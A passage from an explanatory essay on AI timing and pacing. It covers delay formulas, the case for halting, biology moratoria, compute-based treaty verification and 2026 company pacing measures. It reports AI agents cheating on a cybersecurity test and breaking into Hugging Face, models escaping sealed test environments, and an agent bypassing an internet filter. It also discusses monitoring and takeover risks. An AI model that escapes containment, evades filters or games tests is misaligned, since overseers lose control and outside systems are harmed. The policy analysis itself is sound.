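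How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones first assumes *logarithmic utility*, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Under this assumption, people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, so that well-being can never rise above a fixed ceiling, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have accepted a 4 per cent risk. If each year of use carries a 2 per cent risk instead of 1, the expected loss is equivalent to 12 per cent of consumption and the gain is still 10 per cent, so under either assumption they should not use the AI at all.

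Few people could say which of these assumptions describes them, yet the choice between them changes the answer from 40 years to less than five. Jones found one important exception to the cautious result. Much larger risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer, because its benefits then do not fade the way those of extra money do.

Waiting does not make AI safer in Jones's simple model. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* by adding the option to pause for safety progress. His code at first found solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. After correcting it in August 2025, he reported that pausing was the best choice for some parameter values.

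### Counting only people who are alive now

The main benefit of superintelligence in Bostrom's 2026 paper is longer life. He considers only the interests of existing people, who have about 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

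When he allows for waiting, he gets a formula very like the one above. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying now, 1/40, and *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The best delay is

*t* = ln(*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁))/*r*

or zero if this is negative. With *p* and *r* both at 10 per cent, the best delay is zero, whereas the first formula gave 16 years. The main difference is the cost of waiting. An average person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, more than twelve times the 0.2 per cent state risk in the earlier example. About 170,000 people die every day, or a billion in 16 years, which is more than the 380 million lives that the delay was worth. Bostrom's formula can still favour waiting if the danger is large enough. With *r* at 10 per cent, some delay is worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 19 per cent, and at 50 per cent the best delay is about nine years.

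The two formulas give different results because they measure different losses. A death from heart disease leaves humanity's future intact, so the first formula leaves it out. Bostrom's formula counts that death but gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. Anyone who accepts Parfit's argument about those generations should think Bostrom's formula allows far too little delay. Bostrom noted that his earlier work had shown even very long delays could be best if future generations count. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not defend considering only existing people as the correct view, though it might be part of a better one.

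The advice people give on timing also depends on whose interests they count. Old and sick people have less time to wait, so by Bostrom's reasoning they should want an earlier launch than healthy young people should. Binder similarly warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than is best for humanity.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach a system capable of superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to progress unusually fast for some weeks or months once such a system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help with their work. He also models safety tests. The best policy then adjusts to the evidence, as the adaptive speed limit does, by launching sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

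Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. That reading fits Bostrom's advice about the years before the system exists much better than his advice about what to do afterwards.

The case for the late pause depends on most of the danger coming at deployment. If somebody could steal the finished system, or it could escape control during testing, a company that rushed to build it would have run part of the step risk before the pause began. A company acting alone also might not be able to pause for long. Bostrom thinks the leading company is currently only a few months ahead.

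## The argument for halting, and what past moratoria achieved

Bostrom's plan to build a system capable of superintelligence and then pause requires developers to recognize when they have reached the right point, and competitors to let them stop there. People who want to halt the work much earlier doubt that either will happen. They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, that the first serious failure may leave no chance to try again, and that guiding the technology takes time that competing developers will not allow unless something makes them stop.

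Developers create an AI model by running a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the model does well, and nobody can read those numbers as an engineer reads a program. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, conclude that nobody can reliably give a model a particular goal or explain why it made a particular choice. They point out that users can still trick leading models into giving answers the developers tried to prevent, and that some models cheat on tasks or lie. These failures show that current methods are unreliable, but they do not show how good the methods will be when somebody can build a superintelligence.

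In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the first superintelligence to a space probe. NASA's Mars Observer cost $813 million and flew for 330 days before engineers lost contact with it, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Nobody could replace the valve after launch. A superintelligence that went wrong could likewise prevent a second attempt, for instance by killing the people who would try again.

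Three other writers on AI safety, Paul Christiano, Sam Marks and Joe Carlsmith, have stressed that developers can learn from earlier failures that kill nobody, for example if a weaker model is caught trying to deceive them. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had never denied this, and that the question is whether developers will learn enough. Suppose a superintelligence could fail fatally in 20 independent ways, and work on weaker models has cut the chance of each to 1 per cent. The chance of avoiding all 20 is then 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent. But if three of them never show up in weaker models and each still has a 20 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding all 20 falls to 43 per cent. Nobody knows how many dangers would fail to show up in weaker models. A review in Lawfare similarly calls the thesis of Yudkowsky's 2025 book unproven,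 partly because so much depends on what happens before the first superhuman system.

Even good safety research may achieve little if nobody can act on it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a simple framework from Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its models stay below the level of ability it knows how to handle. Suppose, on an invented scale, that models are at level 5 and rise by one level a year, while developers can handle level 6 and improve by half a level a year. The models overtake the safeguards after two years. If companies race and the models rise by two levels a year, this happens after eight months. Good tests might reveal when it happens, but they would help only if somebody could then hold the models back while the safeguards caught up. Laws and agreements between rival governments also take time, no matter how clever the AI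 is.

This shows only the value of being able to stop, which a supporter of steering could accept without halting development. The case for stopping now depends on the dangers of stopping late. Scher and colleagues think nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control the computers that can run it, which would be much more intrusive than controlling the few places that can train one.

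AI companies hope to gain time by having AI do the safety research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if the companies were far more careful than they are, but consider it an irresponsible gamble because an AI capable enough to solve the safety problem may be too dangerous to use.

### From a six-month pause to an international halt

People who accept some or all of this argument have asked for very different things. The best-known demand is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to one. During the pause, the companies and independent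 experts would write shared safety rules, and other AI research would continue. No leading company announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one.

The signatories wanted the new rules to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months would have been very little time to achieve that, particularly if nobody knew how to begin. But it might have been enough to show that rival companies could stop together, which would have been useful.

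The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a longer halt, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. FLI lists 71,390 signatures on the statement's website and 134,015 on FLI's open letters page. One signatory, Stuart Russell of CSER's advisory board, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

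Both conditions are vague. If 80 of 100 leading researchers thought a design was safe, a company could call that a consensus and a critic could point to the other 20. The text also doesn't specify which country's public has to approve. In FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) reports a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In the same release, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95 per cent do not want a race to superintelligence. His figure seems to come from the finding that only 5 per cent support the present lack of regulation, but somebody can want more rules and still want to win the race. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence of support for the statement.

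In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky called for governments to shut down all large computer clusters for training AI, with no exceptions for themselves or their armed forces. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that anything short of an effective treaty would be a "sad little consolation prize", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

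MIRI's researchers want such a treaty to last until safety researchers have years of proven success and agree on what works, which might take decades. They think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask for less. They argue against racing to build AGI, and mention a collective decision not to build it as one option if the risks are too high. Short of that, governments could agree on compulsory safety tests while development continued, so someone can accept their argument and still favour guiding AI rather than halting it.

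### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

FLI's letter cited restrictions on biological research as evidence that society can stop a dangerous technology. The most famous example began in July 1974, when eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment with *recombinant DNA*, which combines genes from different organisms. One kind gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other put genes from animal viruses into bacteria.

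Researchers kept to the moratorium for about seven months, until the Asilomar meeting in February 1975 replaced it with safety rules. No inspectors visited laboratories. Biologists relied on their colleagues' word and on the fact that a paper describing a forbidden experiment would embarrass its author. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. In 1978 scientists engineered bacteria to make human insulin.

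The moratorium therefore did very little harm to a useful technology. Its benefits are harder to show, since most of the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared. But the biologists could not have known that in 1974, and they gave up little by waiting seven months to find out how to proceed more carefully.

### Bird flu, 2012–13 and 2014–17

In January 2012, after the bird flu experiments on ferrets, 39 influenza researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. They included the heads of the two laboratories responsible, Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments consider the rules, and the pause ended up lasting a year. Again nobody inspected the laboratories, but few laboratories had the equipment and the virus, and the leaders of those that did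 had signed. Other influenza research continued. The pause delayed new experiments, but the two disputed papers on the earlier ones were still published in 2012.

The second stop came from the US government. In 2014 federal laboratories had several accidents, including one in which staff may have been exposed to live anthrax. Lipsitch and other scientists called for limits on experiments that could create a pandemic virus. That October the White House paused new federal funding for work that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. NIH could check its own grants but not private or foreign laboratories, and it exempted some projects.

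The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when officials began reviewing risky proposals one by one. The government later approved new bird flu experiments under that system. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another stop to federal funding for this kind of dangerous research, so more than a decade of pauses and reviews had not settled whether the government should fund it.

### Lipsitch and Smith

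The American funding pause was in force when CSER hosted the debate between Lipsitch and Derek Smith. Lipsitch's estimate of at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year is an average over many years with no deaths and a very rare year with a great many. According to Hebden, Lipsitch thought an accidental release unlikely but said that the resulting pandemic could kill more than a billion people. A 1 in 500,000 chance per laboratory-year of a pandemic that kills a billion people gives an average of 2,000 deaths. If the true average were a thousand times lower, each laboratory would still cause two deaths a year on average, among people who never agreed to the experiment.

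Smith replied that the experiments could show which mutations matter and how well existing vaccines would work, and could guide preparations for a natural pandemic. If a natural bird flu pandemic had a 1 per cent chance of starting each year and would kill 10 million people, it would cause an average of 100,000 deaths a year. If a year's work in one laboratory helped prevent more than 2 per cent of that yearly average, it would save more lives than the 2,000 in Lipsitch's estimate.

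Nobody has measured that percentage. Lipsitch has also argued that safer experiments could provide much of the same knowledge. If he is right, the only benefit of the dangerous ones is the extra knowledge they provide, which may be small. A pause lets people have this argument before the next experiment, but neither pause produced figures that both sides accepted.

### Mirror bacteria, since 2024

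The most recent case, mirror bacteria, is the closest to an existential risk. Many of life's molecules have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins in living things consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would have the opposite handedness in all of these. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to infect or digest it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with very little to stop it.

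In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and asked funders not to support attempts to do so. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards making a mirror cell. The group thought mirror bacteria were probably at least ten years away. They did not object to individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

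At conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed where research should stop. Many wanted to rule out making mirror bacteria, but they disagreed about earlier steps such as building a mirror ribosome, which would let a mirror cell make its own proteins and would also help chemists make drugs. At the end of 2025, the halt still depended on scientists' restraint and funders' decisions. No treaty specifically banned mirror bacteria, and there were no inspectors. The halt has been easy to keep so far because nobody can yet make mirror bacteria.

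### Why the stops held, and how AI compares

All these stops involved few people. The leading bird flu researchers could all sign one short statement. Few companies can train a frontier AI model, so the number of organisations is not the main obstacle. But an AI company that waits risks losing its customers and investors, whereas biologists who waited a year risked losing a discovery to a rival. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Companies that paused some of their own work in 2026 faced the same problem on a smaller scale.

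The forbidden experiments were also fairly visible. University biologists publish to build their reputations and describe their plans in grant applications, so a secret experiment would have done little for their careers. An AI company can profit from a model without publishing its methods. But large data centres need huge amounts of electricity and are much harder to hide than a few laboratory samples.

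Less money was at stake in biology than in AI. In 1974 nobody was selling products made with recombinant DNA, and the biotechnology company Genentech was not founded until two years later. Bird flu experiments had almost no commercial value, and mirror bacteria have none yet. AI companies already sell their models and need better ones to stay ahead. MIRI's plan would let them keep selling existing models, but even its supporters expect it to impose costs on industry and financial markets.

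Biologists usually had a safer way to get much of what they wanted. After Asilomar they used weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, and chemists can make mirror molecules without a living cell. The equivalent for AI would be specialised systems for tasks such as driving or medical research, and MIRI's draft would exempt some of these. Such systems may satisfy a hospital that wants to find tumours, but not an investor who is paying for a machine that can do every job.

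The moratoria on biological research were also short or, in the case of mirror bacteria, forbade something still years away. Even the three-year American pause covered only a small part of virology. None of these cases shows that governments could stop a profitable technology for decades.

Some moratoria have failed, and leaving them out would make moratoria look too reliable. At a summit in 2015, scientists called it irresponsible to create babies from gene-edited embryos until important conditions were met. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it, and most of his colleagues learned of the work only then. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years. Disapproval from colleagues works best on people who want to publish, which armies and AI companies don't have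 to do.

### Checking a halt through computer chips

Supporters of a halt therefore want inspections rather than promises. Their plans rely on the fact that companies need specialised chips for training. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Developers would have to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance to a new international agency and give it the code. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took about four and five times the 10²⁴ limit, respectively.

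Governments would also have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues propose finding hidden chips through sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

The limit of 16 chips makes sense with today's technology. One H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would need four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so someone who hid a cluster just under the limit could not train a forbidden model quickly.

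Better algorithms would invalidate this calculation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after four years a run of about 1.2 × 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and the chips in the basement would finish it in 18 days. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, proposed a worldwide cap of 10²⁴ operations, with one international laboratory allowed to exceed it. At the same rate of progress, a run at that cap in 2025 would have achieved as much as a run with roughly nine times as many operations in 2023.

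MIRI's plan therefore also restricts research on better algorithms, and this restriction is the hardest part of the plan to enforce. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and encourage their coworkers to report violations. But a researcher can test an idea on a small model and remember the result, and inspectors can't monitor what she remembers. The plan might greatly slow research without stopping it. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* concludes that governments should act soon, because within a few years the necessary computers could be too small to monitor.

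An authoritarian government could also misuse such monitoring, including a list of AI researchers and control over data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think the alternative is worse, since a handful of people at one company could end up controlling a superintelligence. Their argument is strongest if somebody would otherwise build one soon and manage to control it. If superintelligence is many decades away, governments would have these surveillance powers long before the danger they were meant to prevent.

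### Competition between states

Even perfect monitoring would not make a government want to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the problem as a game in which two countries each choose whether to race. The table gives one country's payoffs, first as a supporter of racing might see them and then as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise them.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
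| Country holds back | 3, revised to 5 | 0 |
| Country races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

With the original numbers, a country gets more by racing whatever its rival does: 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race because haste makes accidents and war more likely. They lower the payoff to a country that races alone because a rival could end its lead by stealing its model or sabotaging its data centres. They raise the payoff when both hold back because the two countries can then cooperate on reducing the risks.

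In the revised game, each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 5*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better if *q* is more than one third. Only the order of the payoffs matters to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, so the figure of one third is illustrative. But the existence of a threshold shows why inspections help, since they give each country a reason to believe that *q* is high. Sanctions also help, by making racing less profitable.

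A government that rejects the revised payoffs will still see a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore largely about facts, such as how dangerous racing is and how much the winner would gain. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted that China was racing to build AGI. They relied partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's former executive director, who found no support for the idea in China's public statements or investments. If they were right, an American decision to race could have led China to start racing too.

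Yudkowsky and Soares expect fear to make countries cooperate. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that no leader who understood the danger would want to build a superintelligence, because it would kill that leader too. They would accept military force as a last resort against a country that went ahead anyway, and they cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. But they concede that a reckless leader might accept a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone for a 95 per cent chance of great power. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent risk of extinction should persuade governments to stop, but Yudkowsky and Soares's example suggests that some leaders who put the risk near 10 per cent might gamble.

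The nuclear precedent is also only partly reassuring. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers fairly low, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons outside it. Four failures in more than half a century are tolerable if the weapons stay unused. By Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, a single superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone, so a treaty that worked as well as the nuclear one could still fail completely. This is Bostrom's old objection to bans that not everyone obeys. However, a ban that delayed the first superintelligence by 20 years would give safety researchers that much more time, even if somebody eventually broke it.

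Force could also cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Governments might try to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but are unsure whether it is wise. If data centres became too secure to hack, governments could sabotage them only with missiles, and one might fire at a nuclear power because of a mistaken report. Such threats would not stop algorithms from improving.

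According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members of its draft treaty would not have to enforce the ban on countries outside the treaty, but they would have to assist or not impede reasonable measures by others. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for the full agreement. They suggest starting with openness and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions later, as past arms control treaties did. This is more realistic than expecting an immediate halt, but it takes time, and by their own account each year of delay makes a halt harder to verify.

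## What AI company leaders advise on pace, and what they do

Governments have not agreed to halt frontier AI, so the companies that build it still largely decide how fast it advances. During 2026, many of their leaders argued publicly that it was advancing too fast or soon would be. They used similar language but asked for different things.

### What the leaders asked for

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324 and listed among them Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

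The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. For example, two companies that agreed to train fewer models would each need a way to check that the other had done so. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the request and pointed out that it was for mechanisms to use later, not for a pause or a slowdown now. OpenAI as a company also backed the request, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes, but only on the ground that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

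The US government was already holding back some products. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls had taken two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use for several weeks, and that officials' findings had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. These measures affected what the companies could offer customers but did not stop them from training their next models.

By September, some leaders wanted AI progress to slow soon. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's *agents* (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

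A few days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies improve their models' abilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of AI, as Good had predicted in 1965. The other was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

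His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
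3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he did not say how much slower progress should be. He thought the 2023 proposal for a six-month pause made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak models of the time. He believed that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger. In the formula for the best delay, these views imply that *r*, the yearly rate at which preparation reduces the risk, was close to zero in 2023 and is high now.

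Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Neither has publicly specified a pace.

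Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, first wrote only "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would steer AI development rather than slow it, and it would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a model a company withholds can still help build the next one.

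According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had held back one of its own models. He seems to think each company can judge for itself when to wait.

The governments whose help the plan requires were cool towards it. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. (The United States and China did agree that month to set up a hotline for AI incidents.)

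On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and outlined a law instead. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and a government body could block models that failed independent tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the law would also require embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor, and safety thresholds companies must meet before going further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a much stricter bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence.

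### What Anthropic did

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs at each level of model ability. Under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic withdrew the pledge rather than breaking it, but the change removed most of the pledge's purpose, because a company with a long lead can easily wait even without a pledge. Amodei has since written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the new condition for pausing will almost never be met.

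In August Anthropic stopped using some of its riskier training tasks for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). During earlier tests, Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed environments and into other organisations' real systems.

Amodei's September essay did not obviously slow Anthropic's launches. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). It released two more frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, according to Actualno's Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. These launches did not break a promise, because Amodei had warned that progress would still seem fast and had not specified a pace.

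Amodei's November announcement is easier to check. Anthropic has delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which uses most of the data. Anthropic wants to use the time to improve the model's alignment and make the model harder to steal. The company has so far found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied by January. Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay.

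Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But he had hoped the whole industry would gain at least a year, about nine times as long, and a six-week wait achieves little if Anthropic's competitors do not wait too.

The second measure bars a new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for its first 14 days, except on safety. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new model every 180 days and work on the next one stopped completely during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by 8 per cent and a 90-day wait by 50 per cent. The real effect would be smaller because the company's researchers can keep using the previous model.

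### What OpenAI and the others did

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release. It kept its largest planned run of this training on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, on 3 September, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

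On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tool use, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

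A company loses much more by giving up a finished product than by publishing an essay. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had further safeguards, and it is unclear whether it has met that condition. Actualno reports that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing frontier models during the autumn, and that the companies explained they meant to moderate the pace of their work rather than stop it.

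Google seems to have slowed down least. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although a Google manager had spoken in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development that alarmed Amodei. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand its computing infrastructure and develop AI. Hassabis and Musk had both publicly supported Amodei, but neither had promised to slow down his own company.

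### The White House accord and the outside evaluators

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, set up a board committee and work with an outside auditor or evaluator. These measures monitor AI development but do not slow it. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report.

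Evaluators inside a company still matter to the question of pace, because outsiders cannot tell whether the company has kept a promise to go slowly. If a researcher at Anthropic gave a new model a forbidden task on its fifth day, only someone inside could find out. Testing the finished product is not enough for safety either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

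The companies' promises soon conflicted with their wish to keep secrets. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports.

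Ten days later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Its six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions. METR can object to these in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

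METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but concludes that they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This is good evidence that METR can contradict the company that gives it access. However, a pacing rule would need faster reviews, since this one came out almost four months after the date of the models it covered, and by then Anthropic had released newer ones.

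OpenAI was slower to let outside evaluators in. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

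Each organisation has a limited task. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

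Altman had promised access like an employee's, but this is clearly less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, they must inform the company before any serious conversation.

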